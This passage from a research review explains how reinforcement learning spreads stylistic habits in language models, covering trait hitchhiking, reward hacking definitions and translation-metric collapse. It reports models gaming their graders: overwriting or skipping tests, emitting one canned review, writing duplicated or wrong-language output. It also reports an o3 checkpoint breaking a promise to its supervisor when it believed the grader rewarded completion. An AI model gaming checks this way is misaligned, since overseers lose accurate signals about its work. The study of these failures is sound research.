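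Normalisation therefore amplifies a small bias most when the other differences are small. That could happen with easy sentences, which the policy translates accurately every time, or late in training, once the policy has fixed most of its errors. Training would then probably bring mainly real improvements at first and more of the stylistic drift later, so a developer who looks only at early outputs could miss the drift.

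### The Price equation

So far the scorer has rewarded archaic wording directly. But GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a style that doesn't affect the score can also spread if it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with an equation that the population geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to track how traits change under natural selection.

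Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in an output, for example 1 if it contains an archaic word and 0 if it doesn't. Let $T$ be the average of $s$ over everything the policy writes. One update multiplies the probability of each output by some factor $\omega$, and because the new probabilities must still add up to one, the average of $\omega$ under the old policy is exactly 1. Allow for the possibility that the update also changes an output's trait score, by $\Delta s$. The change in the trait's average level is then

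$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega (s + \Delta s)] - \mathbb{E}[s].$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[\omega] = 1$, the last term can be written as $\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, which turns part of the expression into a covariance:

$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}.$$

The selection term is positive when the update favours outputs with the trait. If one update makes every archaic translation 1.5 times as likely, the share rises from 2% to 3% and the covariance is 0.01.

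The transmission term measures how much the trait score of a fixed output changes. It is zero for properties of the text itself, because "did he await" is archaic whichever version of the policy wrote it. The term matters for traits measured inside the network, because the same sentence can produce different activity there after an update.

The result of Shapira and colleagues is a special case of the Price equation. If training goes from the reference policy to the ideal solution in one jump, $\omega$ equals $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and the selection term becomes their formula. The Price equation also holds when training doesn't reach the ideal solution, or doesn't optimise a reward at all. However, it only describes how the update redistributed probability and doesn't explain why.

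Soubki and colleagues offer two analogies from biology. In the first, Dmitry Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. In the second, male long-tailed widowbirds with experimentally lengthened tails mated more successfully. The foxes are the better analogy for hitchhiking, since the widowbird case seems closer to a biased scorer, with females responding to the tail itself.

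### Testing trait hitchhiking

In their cleanest demonstration, Soubki and colleagues use a table of probabilities as the policy instead of a language model. The table covers 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action has a hidden quality that determines how likely it is to earn a reward. An action may also have a trait that isn't used to calculate the reward, and the researchers set how strongly this trait correlates with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the rewards were identical in all settings. Training could not produce the trait when no action had it.

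The Price equation reproduced these changes exactly, as it had to, because with a finite table the equation is an arithmetic identity and the researchers could evaluate every term. The experiment does show that correlation alone is enough for a trait to spread. It also shows how many samples an estimate needs. With at least 64 outputs per update, the estimated total change was within about 0.005 of the true value, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.024.

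Next they trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in the control runs, each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B". The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

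The hints' influence on the model was measured using 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that same answer when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint by the end of training. Models trained with less reliable hints, or none, showed almost no such effect. With four options, a hint that is correct 25% of the time carries no information, so it makes sense that models learned to ignore it. The Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes, averaged over three runs per condition.

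Whether this counts as hitchhiking is debatable. The reward program didn't use the hint, but copying a hint that is correct 75% of the time is an effective way to earn rewards, especially for a model that is bad at arithmetic. The copying therefore contributed to success in training rather than merely accompanying it. Archaic wording in a translation would be a purer example, because it does nothing to make the translation more accurate.

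In the third experiment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Before training Qwen3.5-2B on grade-school word problems, they picked five features that tended to be active when the model answered correctly, five when it answered wrongly, and five with almost no relation to correctness. They trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so a given text always produced the same measurements and the transmission term was zero.

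Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The unrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall, although some changed temporarily. For individual updates, the Price estimates correlated at 0.98 with changes measured on separate samples. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates. The share of correct answers in training rose from 16% at the start to 63% at the end and was still rising well after those early updates, so a feature's early link with reward didn't keep changing its activity for as long as the model was learning.

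When the researchers trained all the layers instead, transmission became important for some features. One feature associated with correct answers became less active over the first three updates. Selection had raised its average level by about 0.10, because the policy was writing more of the texts that activated it, but the network's response to any given text had weakened by about 0.15. Measuring only the overall level would have hidden the selection. Stylistic drift in the output is simpler to study because a given text has the same wording at every checkpoint.

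### A judge that selected a register

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tracked how a register spread during training and compared that spread with what the scorer rewarded. They trained a small version of Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that in each one, as formalised, no action could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model had to argue each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

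For each prompt, the policy wrote eight arguments and then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. A verdict that reversed with the order counted as a tie. The policy's overall preferences became the reward, minus a penalty for arguments that were long compared with others in the group.

On its second pass through the training set, the policy answered the same dilemmas with shorter sentences, fewer concessions such as "though" and "even if", and far more words of obligation such as "must" and "should" than on its first. The use of obligation words rose by about one standard deviation, or a quarter of one after adjusting for the longer answers. Of the 101 linguistic features measured, the reward favoured these words most strongly.

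To connect the changes with the judge's preferences, the researchers estimated how an answer's advantage varied with each feature among answers to the same prompt. Of the features that shifted consistently in all three training runs, half had a statistically significant association with reward. Of those, 82% moved in the rewarded direction, compared with the roughly 50% expected if reward had played no part. Across all the register features, the correlation between reward and change was 0.61. But linguistic features tend to move together, so the individual features don't provide dozens of independent confirmations.

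The policy learned one way of sounding decisive and used it for everything, much as the policy in the running example uses "did he await" in instruction manuals. Neither the source texts nor the ethical theories explain this register well. When the researchers replaced the novels with synthetic dilemmas, 69% of the significant shifts recurred at nearly full strength. Most features changed in the same direction under all five ethical perspectives. Kantian vocabulary even became rarer in answers to the Kantian prompts, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000.

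Bulleted items and echoes of the scholar persona assigned in the prompt spread even though answers with more of them scored slightly lower than others in their group. Ordinary hitchhiking can't explain this, because a feature that accompanied rewarded ones within the group would have been positively associated with reward. The carry-over term in the update rule from *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* may explain it, since reinforcing some answers can change the probability of unsampled ones. The Price equation would still hold, because its covariance uses the actual change in each output's probability, not the reward that output received.

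The reward also failed to control answer length. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, even though a length penalty almost exactly cancelled the judge's preference for longer answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues explain that the penalty compares each answer only with others in its group, so it doesn't change if all eight answers grow by 300 words. They suggest that the growth came partly from the new register, because the rewarded expressions tended to occur in longer answers.

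The register barely improved the judgments themselves. On ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test, the trained policy changed its verdict less often when the options were reversed (6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%), but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Before training, the judge had agreed with human ratings on 78.5% of the argument pairs for which it gave a consistent verdict, so its preferences weren't arbitrary. Even a reasonably accurate judge can select a style that helps little outside the judge's own comparisons.

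The study has limits as evidence about scorers in general. The researchers ran each training configuration only once. The judge shared its weights with the policy and changed along with it, so training with a fixed judge might have produced a different register. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation, so the register grew without the step that gives a small score gap as much influence on training as a large one.

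### Explaining drift and forecasting it

The Price equation can explain a drift after it has happened. A developer who has saved two versions of a policy can sample outputs from the earlier one, compute how much more or less likely each became under the later one, and check whether the gains went to outputs with the trait. Because this calculation requires the later version, Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting rather than forecasting. Predicting a whole run would also require knowing how the covariance will change as the policy does, and they leave that problem open.

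Even a perfect account doesn't identify the cause. A positive covariance for archaic wording could arise if the scorer favoured the wording itself, if the more accurate translations happened to be archaic, or if a change learned on novels had carried over to manuals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it across reinforcement learning pipelines. It focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour, where the authors think qualitative arguments dominate the discussion and measurements would give people common ground. Such a breakdown would be just as useful for a style, since the right remedy depends on which pressure is responsible.

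The exponential formula makes a forecast, but developers seldom have the inputs it needs. They would have to know the bonus on the policy's own outputs, including rare ones that may come to dominate, but a scorer is least reliable on styles that were rare in its training data. The bonus would also have to stay constant, and it may not have when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues let the judge change with the policy. By the end of training, that judge left 47% of human-written argument pairs unresolved, up from 34%.

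The direction of a drift is easier to predict than its size. Under weak optimisation, a trait should spread if outputs with it score higher on average. For the features inside Qwen, early correlations with reward generally predicted the direction of change. In the running example, a developer could sample the untrained policy, find that its archaic translations score 0.02 higher, and reasonably expect training to produce more of them. Whether the final policy uses archaic English in 13% of sentences or in nearly all of them depends on the KL penalty, the length of training, and how much the translations still differ in accuracy as the style spreads.

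## How stylistic drift differs from reward hacking

A policy that has learned to write "did he await" in instruction manuals earns higher scores without translating any better. This resembles reward hacking, but whether it counts depends on the definition. Informal definitions are based on whether the policy did what its designers intended. Formal definitions compare a proxy reward, the score that training raises, with a true reward, which is what the designers care about and usually can't measure.

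### Definitions of reward hacking

The classic examples of reward hacking are blatant. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. For language models that write code, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists overwriting the tests that check the code, deleting assertions, and ending the program early so that it passes.

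Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition. Write $J$ for the average reward that a policy earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change of plan can raise the proxy reward while reducing the number of clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

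The definition is very strict for policies that choose outputs at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Even a scorer that ranks all individual translations correctly can fail. Suppose an awkward, a decent and an excellent translation have true rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the scorer gives them 0, 0.3 and 1. A policy that always writes the decent one has a true reward of 0.8 and a score of 0.3. A policy that writes the awkward and the excellent one equally often averages 0.5 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher score.

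Nearly every learned scorer is therefore hackable, whether or not it has a stylistic bias. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the policy trained on it is any worse.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by its outcome. If a proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs, hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

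The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about stylistic drift. Suppose readers value the reference policy's translations at 0.80. Training makes the translations more accurate, which adds 0.05, but also needlessly archaic, which subtracts 0.03. They are now worth 0.82, which is still above 0.80, so this isn't hacking by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*. But equally accurate translations in plain English would be worth 0.85, and the reward model would score them lower than the archaic ones, so it is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

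### The overoptimisation curve

Overoptimisation means training against a scorer past the point where higher scores still mean better outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

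Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. A larger $\alpha$ means bigger early gains, and a larger $\beta$ makes the gains run out sooner. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

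Larger reward models and more comparisons generally improved gold scores. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from the original. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers should let a policy move, given how many comparisons they have.

Stylistic drift doesn't have to produce this downturn. Gao and colleagues explain why with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If answer length, one of their examples, accompanies quality without causing it, they expect selecting for length to waste some of the optimisation, much as random noise in the scorer would, while the gold score still rises. They attribute the downturn mainly to failures outside the training data, such as answers so long that extra length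 no longer helps.

Their formula for noise shows how little a stylistic bonus may affect the quality curve. Suppose half of all translations are archaic and get a bonus of 0.02, while quality varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance due to quality is 0.0025 and the variance due to the bonus is 0.0001, so real quality accounts for

$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0025 + 0.0001} \approx 96\%$$

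of any extra score that selection achieves. Yet if quality follows a normal distribution, about 69% of the translations that score 0.10 above average are archaic. Selecting them buys almost pure quality and still moves the style from 50% to 69%.

The experiment also leaves out human raters' own biases, because it defines the gold model's labels as correct. Gao and colleagues list this as its main limitation. If real raters like archaic wording, a gold score based on their ratings would rise as the style became more common, and the drift would look like progress.

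### Four questions that sort the cases

Since definitions based on true reward depend on a quantity that nobody can observe, it helps to ask about things that developers can examine:

- Does the score change when someone edits only the feature in question?
- Is the output still a competent attempt at the task?
- Would the designers endorse the preference if they knew about it?
- Does the policy act on beliefs about its grader?

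Editing a stylistic feature out of a response and scoring it again tests whether the scorer rewards that feature. If rewriting "Three days did he await the letter" in plain English lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.86, the scorer rewards archaic wording directly. If the score stays the same, the style must have spread in some other way. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studies an extreme case, the strange and seemingly nonsensical wording in the written-out reasoning of models trained with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Koller proves that optimising such rewards permits unlimited drift in language, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when the model had to learn reasoning that couldn't be drawn out of the base model. A scorer that checks only the final answer has no stylistic preference to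 correct.

Most hacks can be told apart from most drift by whether the policy still does its task well. The translation policy that wrote "conduct the evidence" in Pang and colleagues' experiment fails this test because the phrase is wrong, even though the cause was a scorer that gave higher scores for one word. Whether designers approve of a style depends on the setting. They might welcome archaic English in a translation of a medieval chronicle but reject it in a manual.

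| Case | Score changes if only the feature changes? | Competent attempt? | Would designers endorse the preference? | Acts on beliefs about the grader? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that skips its tests | Yes, if the skipped tests would fail | No | No | Sometimes | Reward hacking |
| Translation that copies the source | Yes, if the scorer rates copied text highly | No | No | Not necessarily | Reward hacking |
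| Accurate but archaic translation | Yes, by 0.02 in the running example | Yes | Not for a plain source | Not necessarily | Stylistic drift from a biased scorer |
| Harmless stylistic trait that hitchhikes | No | Yes | There is no preference to endorse | No | Stylistic drift without a biased scorer |

The table describes typical cases, and a policy can move between rows. If the archaic bonus grew large enough that the policy gave up accuracy to earn it, the translations would stop being competent and the drift would have become reward hacking.

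### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A policy can also adopt a style because it has learned what its grader likes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking, meaning that the model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model may reward hack by skipping difficult tests out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about rewards, and a reward-seeker may behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour.

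For that reason, watching a model's ordinary behaviour can't settle whether it is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They set the grader against the users because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it. They then measured how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions than the second. They did the same with single and double quotation marks and with two styles of error handling. None of these choices has a correct answer, so they cleanly test whether a model follows its grader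 in matters of style.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests also followed the grader's style more than the unmodified versions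 did. The average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not encourage reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. The failed replication therefore doesn't overturn the o3 result, and it remains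 unclear how common reward-seeking is.

Some reward hacking may depend on a model's ability to predict its grader. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the model visibly hacked only once its answers to direct questions also showed that it had learned to anticipate the evaluator. Stylistic drift doesn't require this ability, since it occurred even in the table of probabilities that Soubki and colleagues trained, which can't have beliefs about a grader.

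### Whether drift is just mild reward hacking

Many researchers would call stylistic drift reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts wordiness and sycophancy as reward hacking, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes answer length as a spurious feature that can cause it. The taxonomy in *HARVE* (2026) covers both legal answers padded with Latin maxims and fluent answers that are factually wrong.

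The formal definition of reward hacking supports counting stylistic drift as a form of it. If a scorer adds a bonus of 0.02 for archaic style, an archaic translation that is 0.01 less accurate than a plain one still scores higher, so the scorer is hackable even if its designers don't care about register. If they do care, needless archaism lowers the true reward even when accuracy is unchanged. On this view, a translation full of phrases like "did he await" differs from a program that skips its tests only in how much harm it does.

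Stylistic drift is, by definition, a form of reward hacking whenever it lowers true quality. But that broad label covers problems with different causes, and developers need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Code that skips its tests exploits a particular flaw, which developers can fix by stopping the policy from editing the tests or by rejecting any solution that skips one. A translation written in an archaic style contains no error to reject. If the style spread only because it happened to appear in outputs that scored well for other reasons, the reward model may be neutral toward it and judge everything else correctly, so changing how the model scores archaic words would achieve nothing.

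A remedy for stylistic drift can also leave reward hacking in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, and found a curve like that of Gao and colleagues. Correcting the training objective for answer length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

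Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split training into $k$ rounds and fit a new reward model to fresh ratings each time, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. This counteracts the downturn in the gold score but doesn't recover the optimisation lost to noise, which belongs to the $\alpha$ term. A stylistic bonus that behaves like noise could therefore survive every round, particularly if the new raters have the same taste as the old ones.

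Correcting drift can also reduce the reward a model legitimately earns. Koller proves that, for models trained with verifiable rewards, developers can't limit the drift in language without also limiting the expected reward. Closing a loophole, such as by stopping a program from skipping its tests, takes away only rewards that the program hadn't earned.

### Why drift is harder to notice

A single output can reveal reward hacking, as when a program skips its tests, but stylistic drift is visible only in how often a style appears across many outputs. One archaic translation isn't evidence of drift, because the policy already wrote 2 in 100 that way before training. Similarly, a chatbot's goblin metaphor reads as a joke in one reply, and only someone who reads thousands of replies can see that it has become a habit.

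Reviewers usually check outputs one at a time. A reviewer who compares each translation with its source could approve 20 out of 20 from a policy that now writes archaic English 15% of the time. On average, three of those 20 would be archaic, and a policy at the original 2% would have less than a 1% chance of producing three or more, so counting the archaic translations could reveal the shift. Smaller shifts require much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1,100 translations from each version of the policy. The developer would also have to think of counting archaic words.

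Training curves may not reveal stylistic drift either. Skalse and colleagues describe cases of reward hacking in which the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising, which a developer can detect by measuring quality separately. With the archaic translations, however, the score rises, accuracy may also improve, and a second scorer trained on similar raters' judgments may confirm both gains.

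## Translation

Translation is useful for studying how a reward shapes a policy because the source sentence fixes what the output should mean. Researchers can therefore distinguish a loss of meaning from a change in wording. Some policies have stopped translating altogether while their scores stayed high. Another adopted a classical Chinese style halfway through training and later dropped it, so comparing only its first and last versions would have missed the change.

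### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, first trained translation models in the ordinary way, by imitation of human translations. They then fine-tuned a separate copy to raise each of several metrics, translating between English and German, Chinese or Finnish in both directions. Their method, minimum risk training, is older than GRPO but rests on the same idea. The model proposes 12 translations $\hat{y}$ of each source sentence $x$, the metric compares each one with the human reference $y$, and training minimises

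$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y}\,|\,x;\theta)\, \Delta(\hat{y}, y).$$

Here $\Delta$ is a loss that grows as the metric's score falls. To reduce the sum, the model has to move probability from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones.

Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% but lowered its BLEU score to zero. The model wrote the same German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a copy that differed in one capital letter for another 386. The review praises the hotel's location and staff in clumsy German and includes a nonexistent word for "helpful". It scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was "a".

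Yan and colleagues also used entropy to measure how varied the outputs were. The 3,003 human references were all different, so their entropy was 11.55 bits, the maximum for that many sentences. The collapsed model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 96 sentences.

The translation model had to discover hotel reviews before reinforcement learning could amplify them. Discovery was easy because its training data contained many such reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so it could easily produce one whatever the source. Reinforcement learning then amplified them because BLEURT didn't penalize them. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT fails to penalize them because developers build training sets for metrics from the same translation data, but they didn't test this by removing the reviews.

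BARTScore, a metric with a different design, produced a different collapse. It rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and repeated words are easy to predict. The most frequent output of a German-to-English model trained on BARTScore was "Mallorca!" over and over.

BLEURT was much safer when models translated into English, where training on it also raised scores on two other learned metrics, COMET and UniTE. A developer who had tested BLEURT only on English output would have had no warning of the German hotel reviews.

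### Text in the wrong language

Newer metrics have blind spots too. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations, so they had to use quality estimation. They chose MetricX-24, the predecessor of the Google metric described earlier. One of the models they trained was LLaMAX3-8B, an open model that covers about 100 languages. Reinforcement learning with MetricX-24 as the only reward raised the share of its translations in the wrong language from 7.7% to 92.4%.

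The scores of individual outputs explain the change. MetricX scores range from −25 for the worst translations to 0 for perfect ones. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about making gymnastics safe into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. A Chinese translation with an invented remark about athletes no longer having to worry about safety scored highest, at −2.05. xCOMET, a newer member of the COMET family, gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100.

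Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller policy, learned to exploit another weakness by writing every translation twice. MetricX and xCOMET can work with or without a human reference, and developers train them on inputs in which the reference follows the translation. The second copy therefore took the place of the reference, and the first copy matched it exactly. The 8-billion-parameter models never repeated their translations this way.

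Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two further checks. A language identifier tests whether the output is in the requested language, with an extra step to catch text that mixes languages. A second program matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Let $P$ be the share of the translation's words that have a match in the source, and $R$ the share of the source's words that have a match in the translation. The new reward is

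$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,} \\[4pt] \text{MetricX} + 20 \cdot \dfrac{2PR}{P+R} & \text{if it is right.} \end{cases}$$

Invented content lowers $P$, and omissions lower $R$. The language check alone reduced wrong-language output to 4.0%, but the translations still averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the human translations. Adding word matching reduced the average to 65 tokens.

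As Liu and colleagues raised the weight of word matching from 0 to 20 in validation runs, a multilingual form of BLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while scores on the learned metrics MetricX and xCOMET got slightly worse. They chose the weight of 20 based on BLEU because they suspected that training had inflated the learned metrics' scores. Human evaluators later preferred the resulting policy to the original model in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese comparisons and 51% of English–Kannada ones, and preferred the original in 24% and 10%, respectively. These results confirm an improvement over the original model, but they don't show whether people would also think word matching improved the translations, since the evaluators saw none from a policy trained without it.

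These checks work because they target failures of content and language. "Three days did he await the letter" is in English, and nearly every word has a counterpart in the German, so it would pass both checks about as easily as the plain version. Any bonus MetricX gave to archaic wording would remain in the reward.

### When a readability score takes over

A readability score is a stylistic preference that developers add on purpose. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese, using BLEURT plus a readability score as the reward. For Japanese, the readability score fell when a text contained difficult Japanese words. A policy based on Llama 3.2 avoided such words by writing in English. It answered one prompt with a simplified English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. A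 Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40 and 0.69, so the paraphrase had the higher total.

On the Chinese task, Llama's share of non-Chinese output rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after it. Ichihara and colleagues blame the way GRPO combines rewards. It adds them up first and standardises the total afterwards, so the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence on the update. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

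$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, and the policy learns almost nothing from the first reward. In the Japanese runs for which they plotted both, readability consistently varied more than BLEURT.

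MO-GRPO corrects the imbalance between rewards by standardising each one separately before adding them, so that two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the sum. With MO-GRPO, only 5.6% of the output was in a language other than Chinese. The figure was 70.7% for a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, which was no better than the original GRPO. Omitting the division changes the size of the update but not the balance between the two rewards.

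A heavy penalty for non-Chinese text worked even better than rebalancing, cutting the rate to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. Such a penalty is easy to write once someone has noticed that a policy answers in the wrong language.

Sampling more translations per group worsened the trade-off between readability and BLEURT. In English–Japanese runs with a Japanese base model, going from two translations per group to six raised ordinary GRPO's readability from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered its BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64. This fits the earlier account of discovery.

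The same arithmetic applies inside a single learned scorer. If accuracy and register both affect its score, whichever varies more among the sampled translations has more influence on training. MO-GRPO can't rebalance the two because the scorer combines them into one number.

### A reward model that could recognise GPT-4o

Subtitles are an unusual test of register because the source is casual speech. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) transcribed Chinese dialogue from online videos and trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate it into English. They had no human translations to learn from, so they trained a reward model to score GPT-4o's translations above those of the untrained policy, which it did with 99.5% accuracy.

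The policy nonetheless learned to add content that the speakers never said. Its reward rose throughout training and its translations stayed a normal length, but it ended up worse than a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations. When judged by GPT-4o, the policy's translations first approached the quality of GPT-4o's own and then got worse.

Li and colleagues explain this as a shift in the kind of text the reward model had to score. It had only compared GPT-4o's translations with those of the original policy, whose style soon changed during training. The reward model may also have reached its high accuracy without judging translation quality. Two language models differ in the phrases they tend to use, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking either translation against the Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute the 99.5% accuracy to the uniformity of the data.

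The remedy, RIVAL, alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. After each round of reinforcement learning, the current policy translates the source texts again, and the reward model learns to score GPT-4o's translations above these new ones and some from earlier rounds. One retraining raised the policy's average grade from the GPT-4o judge from 3.26 to 3.68, and its grade for stylistic consistency from 3.48 to 3.89. The next retraining lowered the average to 3.53, even though the policy's COMET-Kiwi score rose slightly.

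To steady the process, Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. Scores in the training languages then rose in every round. But they tested this version on a standard translation benchmark instead of the subtitles, so the steadier progress might be due to the easier material.

Retraining corrects a reward model that no longer scores the policy's outputs accurately, but it also trains the policy to match GPT-4o more closely. If GPT-4o makes casual speech slightly too formal, each new reward model may learn to favour that formality, and a judge based on GPT-4o is unlikely to penalise it. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's grades agree with human ones, which makes the overall gains more credible. That agreement doesn't show whether the judge and the model translations share a particular habit, such as excessive formality.

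### The same meaning in different words

A bilingual reader can spot all the failures described so far by looking at a few outputs. The remaining evidence concerns policies that kept translating competently while their wording changed.

Yan and colleagues reported the earliest hint of this. When they trained an English-to-German model to maximize COMET, COMET rose by 13% and BLEU fell by 15%. The model did not collapse, and BLEURT and UniTE both rose. BLEU fell in all six language directions when they trained on COMET or UniTE. They suggest that the model was moving towards translations that keep the reference's meaning but use different words.

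That is plausible, but BLEU can drop because of synonyms, a more formal register, a different word order, omissions or mistakes. The support from UniTE is also weaker than it looks, because UniTE and COMET are built on the same pretrained network, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics that share a network tend to agree.

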